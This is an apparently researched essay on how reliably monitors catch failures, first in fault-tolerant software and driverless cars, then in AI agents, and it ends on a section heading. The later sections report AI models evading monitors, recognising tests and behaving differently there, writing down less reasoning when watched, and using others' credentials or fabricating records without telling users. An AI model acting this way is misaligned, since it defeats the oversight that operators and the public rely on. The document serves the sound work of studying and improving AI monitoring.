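Suppose 1% of the scenes a driverless car encounters are foggy. In fog, its pedestrian detector fails 10% of the time, and its monitor would miss 10% of failures. In clear weather, neither goes wrong. Averaged over all scenes, each has an error rate of one in 1,000. But both go wrong in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of scenes, or one in 10,000. The covariance between their error rates across scenes accounts for 99% of that figure, even though the detector and the monitor fail independently within the fog.

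If the monitor instead had trouble only in tunnels, it would catch all of the detector's failures. The covariance would then be negative, and the two would fail together less often than if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes negative covariance as possible but unlikely. Engineers rarely know the covariance, and Littlewood and Rushby consider it very hard to estimate.

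Shared parts cause further joint failures. If the detector and the monitor use the same camera, and dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian in one scene in 10,000, the rate of undetected failures is at least one in 10,000, however good both programs are. A shared specification can have the same effect. If it leaves out people in wheelchairs, both programs may ignore them without containing any programming error. Gaps in shared training data similarly cause learned models to fail together.

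### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two small probabilities without knowing the covariance between the failures of two systems. One of them had helped to assess the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that somebody might reasonably make that claim about its design.

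They call a monitor *perfect* if it will never miss a dangerous failure, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain that a monitor is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it isn't. Their result is:

rate of undetected failures ≤ system failure rate × probability that the monitor is imperfect

The proof has four steps:

1. An undetected failure occurs only if the system fails and the monitor misses the failure.
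2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so the monitor must be imperfect.
3. The rate of undetected failures is therefore at most the rate at which the system fails while its monitor is imperfect. This assumes the worst, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.
4. Whether the monitor is perfect was settled when engineers built it and does not vary from case to case. If both figures are known, learning that the monitor is imperfect does not change the probability that the system will fail in the next case, so the two can be multiplied.

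Step 4 would not work for the monitor's miss rate, because a scene where the monitor would miss a failure is probably foggy, and the detector is more likely to fail in fog.

If the system fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is one undetected failure in a million hours. This is the same multiplication as at the start, but the monitor has to meet a much stricter standard, because a monitor that misses one failure in 1,000 is certainly imperfect.

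The bound is also an average over monitors that engineers might have built. Of 1,000 monitors developed to this standard, 999 would miss nothing, but one might miss everything and give its operator no protection.

#### Shared mechanisms and false alarms

The full version of the bound includes the parts that the monitor shares with the system, and the harm done by false alarms:

risk per hour ≤ *c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *F* × *P*₁) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *A* × *P*₂)

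| | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each | *c*₁ | *c*₂ |
| Rate caused by shared parts | *M*₁ | *M*₂ |
| Probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect | *P*₁ | *P*₂ |
| Rate that *P* multiplies | *F*, the system's failure rate | *A*, the false-alarm rate of an imperfect monitor |

Suppose a missed failure costs $10 million and a false alarm $10,000. The system fails once in 1,000 hours, *P*₁ is one in 1,000, and a shared sensor causes one missed failure in a million hours. An imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, *P*₂ is one in 100, and shared parts cause one false alarm in 100,000 hours. The risk is then at most $20 an hour from missed failures and at most 20 cents an hour from false alarms. Without a monitor, the system's risk would be $10,000 an hour.

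Making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would save only another $9 an hour, because the shared sensor causes most of the remaining risk. If a false alarm were as harmful as a missed failure, as it nearly was on Flight 903, false alarms would cost $200 an hour, ten times as much as missed failures.

Littlewood and Rushby apply a similar formula to two systems that can each shut down a reactor. They assume a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the complex system, a 10⁻² chance that the simple one is imperfect, and a 10⁻⁵ probability of failure from common causes. The combined failure probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better verification of the simple system could at most halve this figure. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, because assessors always have some doubt about what they have overlooked.

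### When the assessor is unsure of both numbers

The proof assumes that the system's failure rate and the probability of imperfection are known. An assessor only has beliefs about them, and the same doubt can affect both beliefs.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood what the system was for. If they did, the system fails in one case in 100 and the monitor is certain to be imperfect. If they didn't, neither ever fails. The bound on the chance that both fail together is the system's failure rate multiplied by the monitor's probability of imperfection, and it averages 10% × 1/100, or one in 1,000. Multiplying the average failure rate (one in 1,000) by the average probability of imperfection (10%) gives one in 10,000, a tenth of the correct figure.

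Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by moving such doubts into the allowance for common causes. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a method that works however the beliefs are related, which Littlewood and Rushby summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than one case in 100,000, and 95% confident that the monitor has less than a 1% chance of being imperfect, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that fewer than one case in 10 million ends in an undetected failure.

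If the assessor rules nothing out, the remaining 10% of doubt leaves a bound of about 5% on the average probability of an undetected failure, because the system might always fail in the cases that the assessor doubts. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) consider nearly the same example in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, but their assessor is also certain that the system fails in no more than one case in 1,000 and that the chance of imperfection is no more than 10%. These additions lower the bound to about five in a million. An assessor may therefore gain more from ruling out very high failure rates than from raising confidence in the best estimate.

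Testing gives little support to a claim that a monitor is perfect, because a monitor that fails extremely rarely could also pass every test. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability so small that the monitor will probably never fail in its service life. This adds a small term to the bound but lets successful tests count as evidence for the monitor.

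The number of successful tests may have to be very large, however. In one illustration, which counts a monitor as quasi-perfect if it fails in at most one case in a million, the bound on the probability that the monitor falls short of this standard starts at 78%. It is still 74% after 100,000 successful tests, and falls to about 0.01% after 10 million. A simple monitor that stays the same while the developer updates the AI can keep accumulating such evidence, provided that the cases it has to judge don't change much.

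### A perfect check of the wrong property

Littlewood and Rushby stress that a perfect monitor can still protect little, because the property its designers chose to check may be a poor sign of the failure in question, as the roll rate was on Flight 903.

Suppose a system fails dangerously in one case in 1,000, and 20% of these failures do not violate the property that the monitor checks. One case in 5,000 then ends in an undetected failure, even if the monitor is proved to detect every violation of that property.

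Littlewood and Rushby reject counting the choice of property as part of the monitor's perfection. How well a property matches the danger varies from case to case, and the match may be worst in the cases that are hardest for the system, so the problem of covariance returns. They recommend taking the property from the safety case, as with the fuel distribution on G-VATL, because critical software usually meets its detailed requirements and the mistake is often in those requirements.

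### Which AI monitors could be perfect

A short program that blocks every deletion unless a backup exists could plausibly be perfect. Engineers can prove that the code follows the rule, and tools can generate a monitor from a formal statement of the rule. For the monitor to be perfect, the agent must also have no other way to delete anything, and the record of backups must be accurate. Even then, the monitor covers only deletions without a backup, and the agent may still send a confidential file to the wrong person.

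An operator cannot make this claim about a learned monitor. One observed miss shows that the monitor is imperfect, so the probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound equals the system's own failure rate. For a classifier with 99% coverage in tests, the theorem therefore does not guarantee any reduction in that rate. The classifier will probably still catch many failures, but the operator has to test it on failures the system actually produces to find out how many.

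Language models are commonly used as monitors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), for example, uses one to judge whether AI agents broke rules against exposing personal data or taking destructive actions. If the judge and an agent misunderstand a rule in the same way, the agent will appear to follow it.

### Shared errors of language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of language models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

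When both models in a pair were wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

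Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task with no single right answer. They also describe concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, whose measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges favor models similar to themselves.

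One reason for caution about these results is that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. Also, if the answer key is wrong on some questions, accurate models will tend to give the same answer and have it marked wrong, which would make their errors look more alike than they are. The models are also older than those now in use. Still, the reason two models agree on a wrong answer matters little for monitoring, as long as the answer really is wrong.

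Kim and colleagues' main figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong. A monitor needs both figures. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and a second model flags any answer that differs from its own:

| Second model's errors | Agent's 100 errors that it also gets wrong | Same wrong answer | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
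| Independent, with a 10% error rate | 10 | 33% | 3 |
| Concentrated on the same hard questions | 50 | 33% | 17 |
| Concentrated, with similar wrong answers | 50 | 60% | 30 |

Coverage falls from 97% to 70%, though the second model's overall error rate could be 10% in all three rows. Kim and colleagues saw the effect of such errors when they used the best model from each company to grade other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong if it got that question wrong itself.

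Monitoring an agent can be easier than doing its task. A monitor that reads a log to check whether a backup ran doesn't need to be good at the agent's main task, so the two may make few of the same errors. They are most likely to fail together when the monitor has to solve the agent's problem itself, for example to decide whether a medical recommendation is right.

### Making the monitor different

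Using another company's model as the monitor may not do much to prevent shared failures, though it is the easiest way to make the monitor differ from the system. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face questions, than comparable models from different companies. Similarly, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop conventional software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

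Giving the monitor a different source of information removes more of the dependence. Aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, and an AI agent's monitor can read the database's log instead of the agent's report. But the monitor then covers only what the other source records. Radar, for example, can detect a pedestrian in fog but cannot read a road sign.

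Using different methods can also reduce shared failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe projects that force teams to use different programming languages or tools. For an AI agent, an operator might use both a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and a statistical check for unusual activity. A smaller or less accurate language model may also make different mistakes from the agent, but it will make more of them, so its coverage may still be lower.

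Running the same program again on a slightly different input takes fewer resources. In tests on the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the failure recurred between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. An operator could likewise describe the same action to a monitoring model in different words, or leave out the agent's explanation. This may remove errors that depend on the wording, but it will not help if the model has learned something false.

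Fixed rules offer the strongest guarantee but usually cover the narrowest range of failures. A rule written too broadly to cover more failures will also block legitimate work.

Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus uses different versions of software in some of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against doing so for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing thought the approach would restrict communication between software and systems engineers, who help to catch mistakes in each other's requirements. A team that builds a monitor without talking to the AI's developers might never hear about flaws the developers already suspect.

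An operator should therefore choose a second monitor by how many of the first monitor's missed failures it detects. Suppose a language model detects 70% of an agent's dangerous errors. Adding a second language model that also detects 70% on its own, but only a fifth of the errors the first model misses, raises the total detected to 76%. Adding a set of fixed rules instead, which detects only 40% on its own but half of the errors the first model misses, raises it to 85%.

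## How far a measured detection rate can be trusted

An operator who claims that a monitor has 99% coverage has usually measured this on a set of test failures. The figure can be wrong because the set was too small or unlike real failures, because the system has changed since the test, or because the system behaves differently in tests.

### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a monitor detects all *n* failures in a test. If the failures are independent and the monitor's true coverage is *c*, the probability of this result is *c*ⁿ. A monitor with 90% coverage has a 35% chance of detecting ten failures in a row, so ten detections are weak evidence that coverage exceeds 90%.

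To claim coverage of at least 99% with 95% confidence, the tester needs so many failures that a monitor with only 99% coverage would detect them all at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 299 failures. When coverage is high, the answer is close to 3 ÷ (1 − *c*), because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln *c* is about −(1 − *c*). A claim of 99.9% therefore takes about 3,000 failures. The monitor needs a longer test if it misses any:

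| Coverage claimed with 95% confidence | Failures needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The tester must choose in advance how long the test will be and how many misses it will allow. A monitor with exactly 99% coverage has a 5% chance of detecting every failure in a test of 299. But if the operator runs the test up to five times with new failures and reports the first success, the monitor's chance of passing rises to 23%. A good monitor can also fail the test, since one with 99.9% coverage misses at least one of the 299 failures about a quarter of the time.

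Similar test failures provide less evidence than independent ones. If 300 test failures come from 30 incidents with ten nearly identical records each, the monitor may catch or miss all ten records from an incident together. In the worst case, the test contains 30 independent failures and supports a claimed detection rate of only 90%.

A result for all failures combined does not apply to each failure mode, so each mode must be measured separately. A company whose AI agent wrongly deletes records five times a month would need five years to collect 300 wrongful deletions.

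### Where the test failures come from

Real failures are hard to collect, even when they are fairly common. The company's agent takes a million actions a month and makes 100 dangerous errors, or 300 in three months. Staff would have to find these without the monitor's help, because the test has to count the errors that the monitor misses. That means checking about 3 million actions. At a minute each, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. If the developer made the agent ten times as reliable, finding 300 errors would take about 250 years.

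Testers plant failures to measure a monitor's detection rate, but planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones. Testers can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, and the monitor's designers have probably thought of many of the same kinds. A fabricated record may also lack the clutter of a real one, which makes the error stand out.

Suppose the planted failures used to test a monitor resemble 90% of real failures, and the monitor detects all of that 90% but only half of the other 10%. It would detect every planted failure, however many were used, but only 95% of real failures. Planting more failures would reduce the sampling error but not this difference.

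Replaying real incidents avoids some of this problem. To test a new monitoring system, OpenAI recreated a small set of internal situations in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. However, somebody had already noticed each original incident, so the set may lack the kinds that are hardest to notice. If developers improved the monitor by studying the same incidents, it will also tend to do better on them than on new ones.

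A coverage figure also applies only to activity that reaches the monitor. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

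The same arithmetic applies to a system's failure rate. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in *N* hours, an operator needs about 3*N* hours of testing without a failure.

Showing by testing alone that failures are rare enough is impractical for the most critical systems, as Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, explained in 1993. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* gives the example of airliners. US guidance aims for no catastrophic failure condition in the operational life of all aircraft of one type, which is about a billion flight hours. Engineers can test for about 100,000 hours. To show a rate below one in a billion hours, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

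If an aircraft completes a 100,000-hour test without failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about one in 33,000 hours. If they start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that the aircraft will run another *m* hours without failure after *n* failure-free hours is *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*). After 100,000 failure-free hours, its chance of completing the next billion without failure is only about one in 10,000.

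Measuring a monitor's detection rate separately saves test time only if the tester plants or simulates failures, and the result then depends on how realistic those failures are. Suppose an operator wants to show that undetected failures occur less than once in a million hours. A direct test takes 3 million hours. If the system fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 100, the operator might instead estimate the two rates separately and multiply them. But testing the monitor requires about 300 failures, and the system would take 3 million hours to produce that many on its own.

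### Combining prior confidence with a failure-free record

Engineers often have other grounds for confidence, such as a thorough review of the design and code. Let *p* be the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and *q* the probability that it fails in any given hour if it does have them. Then, as Rushby explains:

probability of *n* failure-free hours = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

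The first term does not shrink as *n* grows. If engineers are 90% sure that the system has no dangerous faults, they can claim that it has at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of hours, which they could never claim from testing alone.

A 90% chance of having no faults is still too low for an airliner, because one in ten aircraft types assessed this way could be expected to have faults. The operator therefore also needs evidence from failure-free operation. Using this evidence requires an assumption about *q*, which nobody knows. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood and Zhao, avoids guessing by using the assumption that gives the worst prediction.

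A worst case exists because a long record rules out some of the possibilities. If *q* were high, a faulty system would probably have failed already. If *q* were extremely low, the system would probably keep surviving. The worst value lies in between. The table compares predictions after *r* failure-free hours, using the formula above with *p* = 90%:

| Period still to come | Chance of no failure, based only on the record | Guaranteed chance with 90% prior confidence |
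|---|---|---|
| *r* hours | 50% | 97% |
| 10*r* hours | 9% | 93% |

These figures explain why Bloomfield and Rushby allow each failure-free period to justify a further period of operation about ten times as long. If a problem appears during that time, the operator can ground the fleet and fix it. Rushby notes that this happened with the Boeing 787.

A high value of *p* is hard to justify for a learned model. Engineers base *p* on requirements, design documents and code, but Rushby points out that for a learned model they have only its training data.

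Confidence that a system has no dangerous faults also falls with each update, unless new evidence raises it. If engineers are 90% sure that the first version has no dangerous faults and 98% sure that each monthly update adds none, then after a year they can be only about 71% sure that the latest version has none. They can count failure-free hours from earlier versions only if they can show that an update did not affect the relevant behavior. This is much harder to show for a retrained model than for a conventional program in which one part has changed.

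### When the monitored system changes

Changing the system can also make an unchanged monitor less effective. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022).

#### The experiment

The driver was a neural network that turned sensor data directly into steering, braking and acceleration. Terrosi and colleagues saved five versions of it from successive stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar, a sensor the driver did not use. It tracked obstacles ahead, estimated their relative speed, and braked if the car came too close to stop safely.

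They tested all five versions on the same 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 routes through a simulated town with four levels of traffic and four random variations of each. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The car first drove each route without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same trip with the monitor, which could brake only during the last two seconds before the original crash. Without this limit, an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car enough to avoid the crash by luck. They measured the monitor's effective coverage, which is the share of crashes it prevented.

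#### A safer driver in a less safe car

The table compares stages 2 and 5, the two safest versions of the driver on its own:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Effective coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
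| More vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The driver improved at every level of traffic, but the monitored car crashed more often. With more vehicles, the driver on its own crashed 26% less at stage 5 than at stage 2, while the monitored car crashed 18% more. An engineer who assumed the monitor's coverage had not changed since stage 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

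Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each version drove 600 trips per traffic level, and a trip could end in only one crash, so the 4% rise in the lightest traffic is weak evidence. The drop in effective coverage is much too large and consistent to dismiss as chance.

Terrosi and colleagues attribute the drop in effective coverage to a change in the mix of hazards. The driver learned to handle many hazards that the monitor could already handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were hard for the monitor. Suppose a driver causes 80 easy hazards, of which the monitor resolves 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it resolves 20%. Effective coverage, the share of all hazards that the monitor resolves, is 76%, and the other 24 hazards end in a crash. If training removes 60 of the easy hazards, effective coverage falls to 55%, even though crashes fall to 18.

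Crashes can rise only if training also adds hazards that the monitor handles badly. With 20 easy hazards and 30 hard ones, the driver causes half as many hazards as before, but 26 end in a crash. The increase in crashes at stage 5 therefore suggests that the driver picked up new dangerous habits as well as losing old ones.

#### How far the result applies

Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. The simulated driver was so poorly trained that even its safest version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in light traffic. They say the experiment proves that the effect can occur but does not show how common it is. Still, they argue that people writing a safety case cannot assume the effect is rare, and they recommend retesting the whole system whenever the learned part changes.

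The monitor in the experiment could prevent crashes but not cause them. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of safe simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that is an average of one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds of safe driving, far too many for a real car. Needless braking could therefore change the result, a question the paper leaves for future work.

It also leaves open whether training the driver on the monitor's alarms would make coverage fall further. Coverage probably would fall, because such training tends to remove the failures the monitor detects and leave the ones it misses.

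### New AI models with old monitors

Developers of AI agents face a similar problem whenever they replace a model, because the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until somebody updates them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports this from an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how AI companies oversee their own coding agents.

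The researchers also warn that companies tend to remove monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem. A rule may have flagged none because it is useless, or because the failure it covers is rare. If a failure occurs once every three years on average, there is a 72% chance that it will not occur in the rule's first year.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehavior. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one simulated test, recent models were better than earlier ones at evading a monitor that read only their actions, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful,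 especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

A developer that releases models often may not have time to write a new safety case for each one. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic instead argues from how each model differs from its predecessor. Thezvi likes this approach but worries that developers could dismiss each small change and keep relying on an argument that no longer holds. For example, if a monitor catches 99% of failures and that rate falls by one percentage point with each of ten releases, no single drop looks alarming, but the share of failures it misses rises from 1% to 11%. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment.

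### Models that recognize tests

A test on the current model can still mislead if the model behaves differently in use. AI developers call a model's ability to recognize a test *evaluation awareness*. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic found that the released model mentioned this possibility more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

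A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on the model's behavior.

The ability may develop as a side effect of ordinary training. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how developers grade or oversee them as capabilities training continued. The increase appeared in capability tests, alignment tests and games.

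#### Better or worse behavior in tests

Models may behave better when they recognize a test. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after recognizing one, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to this recognition, misbehavior increased in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. The following month, Anthropic decided not to publish full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often recognized the scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its real behavior (quoted in Willison, 2025).

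Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a comparison of how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 23% of the real ones.

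The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized the test. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, perhaps because it took the warning for such an instruction.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real sessions only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use. A test can therefore help identify the safer of two models even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both.

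#### The effect on measured coverage

If a model fails less often in tests than in use, the operator will underestimate how much coverage the monitor needs. If the company's agent makes 100 dangerous errors a month but tests suggest it would make only 20, the operator will think 95% coverage is enough to reduce them to one a month, when the monitor needs 99%.

The measured detection rate can also be wrong because an agent may make a different mix of errors in tests than in real use. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of the errors an agent makes openly and 50% of those the agent conceals in its report. If the agent conceals 10% of its errors in tests, the measured rate is about 91%. If it conceals 40% in real use, the rate there is 77%.

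A test can also understate how often a monitor detects misbehavior in ordinary use if testers instruct the model to hide it, because the model may rarely hide anything in ordinary work. Such a test shows how well the monitor detects deliberate evasion, which is useful for a safety case that must allow for it, but does not measure coverage in ordinary use.

A model's awareness of the monitor can also affect the detection rate. OpenAI found that agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网. A monitor that reads this reasoning would have less evidence to work with. In another experiment, the rate at which ten mostly older models followed rules in everyday dilemmas differed by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether researchers told them that anyone might monitor their answers, according to Fadelli's *AI models can answer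 differently when told they are being watched*. The operator should therefore keep what the model knows about its monitoring the same in tests as in use.

Fabricated records avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because the model does not take part in the test. But they cannot show what kinds of failures the model would produce in real use.

### How developers check their tests against real use

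Developers try to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and uses realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. When the model is an agent, another language model simulates its tools' responses based on recorded ones.

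Models can recognize even these tests from inconsistencies in the simulated responses, and OpenAI warns that a scenario that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A low rate of voiced suspicion is also limited evidence that a test is realistic. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than its measures of evaluation awareness can detect. It therefore also relies on other evidence, including monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research on the models' internal workings.

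Developers can also search for failures directly. OpenAI gives AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to vary tasks and surroundings until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Developers can then test whether the monitor would have caught these failures. This is a good way to find gaps in the monitor, but it cannot measure coverage in ordinary use, because the auditors deliberately look for unusual failures. If the monitor misses 20 of 100 failures that they find, its coverage in ordinary use may be much higher or lower than 80%.

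Observing real use avoids artificial tasks, but it can still miss failures. OpenAI notes that its monitors may miss misbehavior, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers cannot see what the model would have done next. An operator who checks a test against the monitor's record from real use may therefore repeat the monitor's mistakes. Audits of randomly chosen actions are a better check, as long as the auditors can recognize the failures.

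A developer can also begin with a limited release. OpenAI gave a small group of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and monitored its use. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access with continued monitoring.

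A limited release reduces the harm from failures that tests have missed, but it is too small to reveal rare ones. In 3,000 tasks, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has only a 26% chance of appearing.

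## Rules for deciding when a deployed AI system must stop

Even an operator who knows exactly how much harm a monitored system still causes has to decide whether it is too much, and there are three standards for deciding. A *fixed limit* requires the residual failure rate to stay below a set number. A *comparison* lets the system run as long as it does less harm than whatever would replace it, such as human drivers. A *balance of benefits and harms* lets it run as long as its benefits outweigh the harm it is likely to cause. These standards can lead to different decisions about the same system.

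### One taxi service, three answers

Suppose a company's driverless taxis cover 10 million miles a year in one city. Without a monitor, they would cause 100 injury crashes a year. The monitor's effective coverage is 80%, so 20 crashes remain. The city has the following figures:

- Its fixed limit is one injury crash per million miles, or 10 a year.
- Human drivers would cause 40 injury crashes over the same distance.
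- Passengers value the service at 50 cents a mile more than their next-best way to travel, or $5 million a year. An injury crash costs $150,000 on average.

Under the fixed limit, the service must stop, because it causes twice as many crashes as the city allows. Under the comparison, it may continue, because it causes half as many as human drivers would. It may also continue under the balance of costs, because 20 crashes cost $3 million and the service is worth $5 million. The table shows how the answers change with the monitor's effective coverage:

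| Effective coverage | Injury crashes a year | Fixed limit | Comparison | Balance of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 80% | 20 | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| 63% | 37 | Stop | Continue | Stop |
| 50% | 50 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The fixed limit requires effective coverage of at least 90%, the balance of costs about 67%, and the comparison just over 60%.

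Two of these figures depend heavily on what passengers would do if the service stopped. If they would take a tram that causes two injury crashes a year over the same distance, the comparison requires coverage of more than 98% and becomes the strictest standard. If they would drive themselves, stopping the taxis would cause 40 other crashes, which the balance of costs should include. The service would then be worth running even if it caused 73 crashes a year, so coverage of 27% would be enough.

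That last result shows the flaw in a rule that only weighs total harm against total benefit. The taxis could injure far more people than human drivers do and still pass, because the rule lets the passengers' convenience offset injuries to pedestrians, who get none of that convenience.

British regulators weigh costs and also set a fixed limit on risk. The Health and Safety Executive generally treats a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death as the most an activity may impose on a member of the public, and a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. If the taxi company could raise coverage from 80% to 85% for $200,000 a year, it would have to do so, because the change would prevent five crashes that cost $750,000.

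### Who has to prove what

To turn a standard into a stopping rule, somebody must decide how much evidence is enough to stop the system. The taxis drive 2.5 million miles in three months. If their true rate of injury crashes were exactly at the city's limit, they would have six or more in only about 4% of quarters, so the city might decide to stop the service after six injury crashes in a quarter. But the service in the example has twice the permitted rate and would still reach six in only 38% of quarters, so it would probably run for months before the rule stopped it.

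The city could instead make the company prove that the service is safe enough. To show with 95% confidence that its injury crash rate is below one per million miles, the company would need about 3 million miles without an injury crash. It drives only 2.5 million in a quarter, so even a service with no injury crashes would fail a quarterly test.

Who must prove their case can therefore matter more than how much proof is required. A reasonable compromise is to demand strong evidence before a service starts or expands, but to act on weaker evidence when a warning sign appears, beginning with restrictions that are easy to reverse.

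### The dispute over driverless cars

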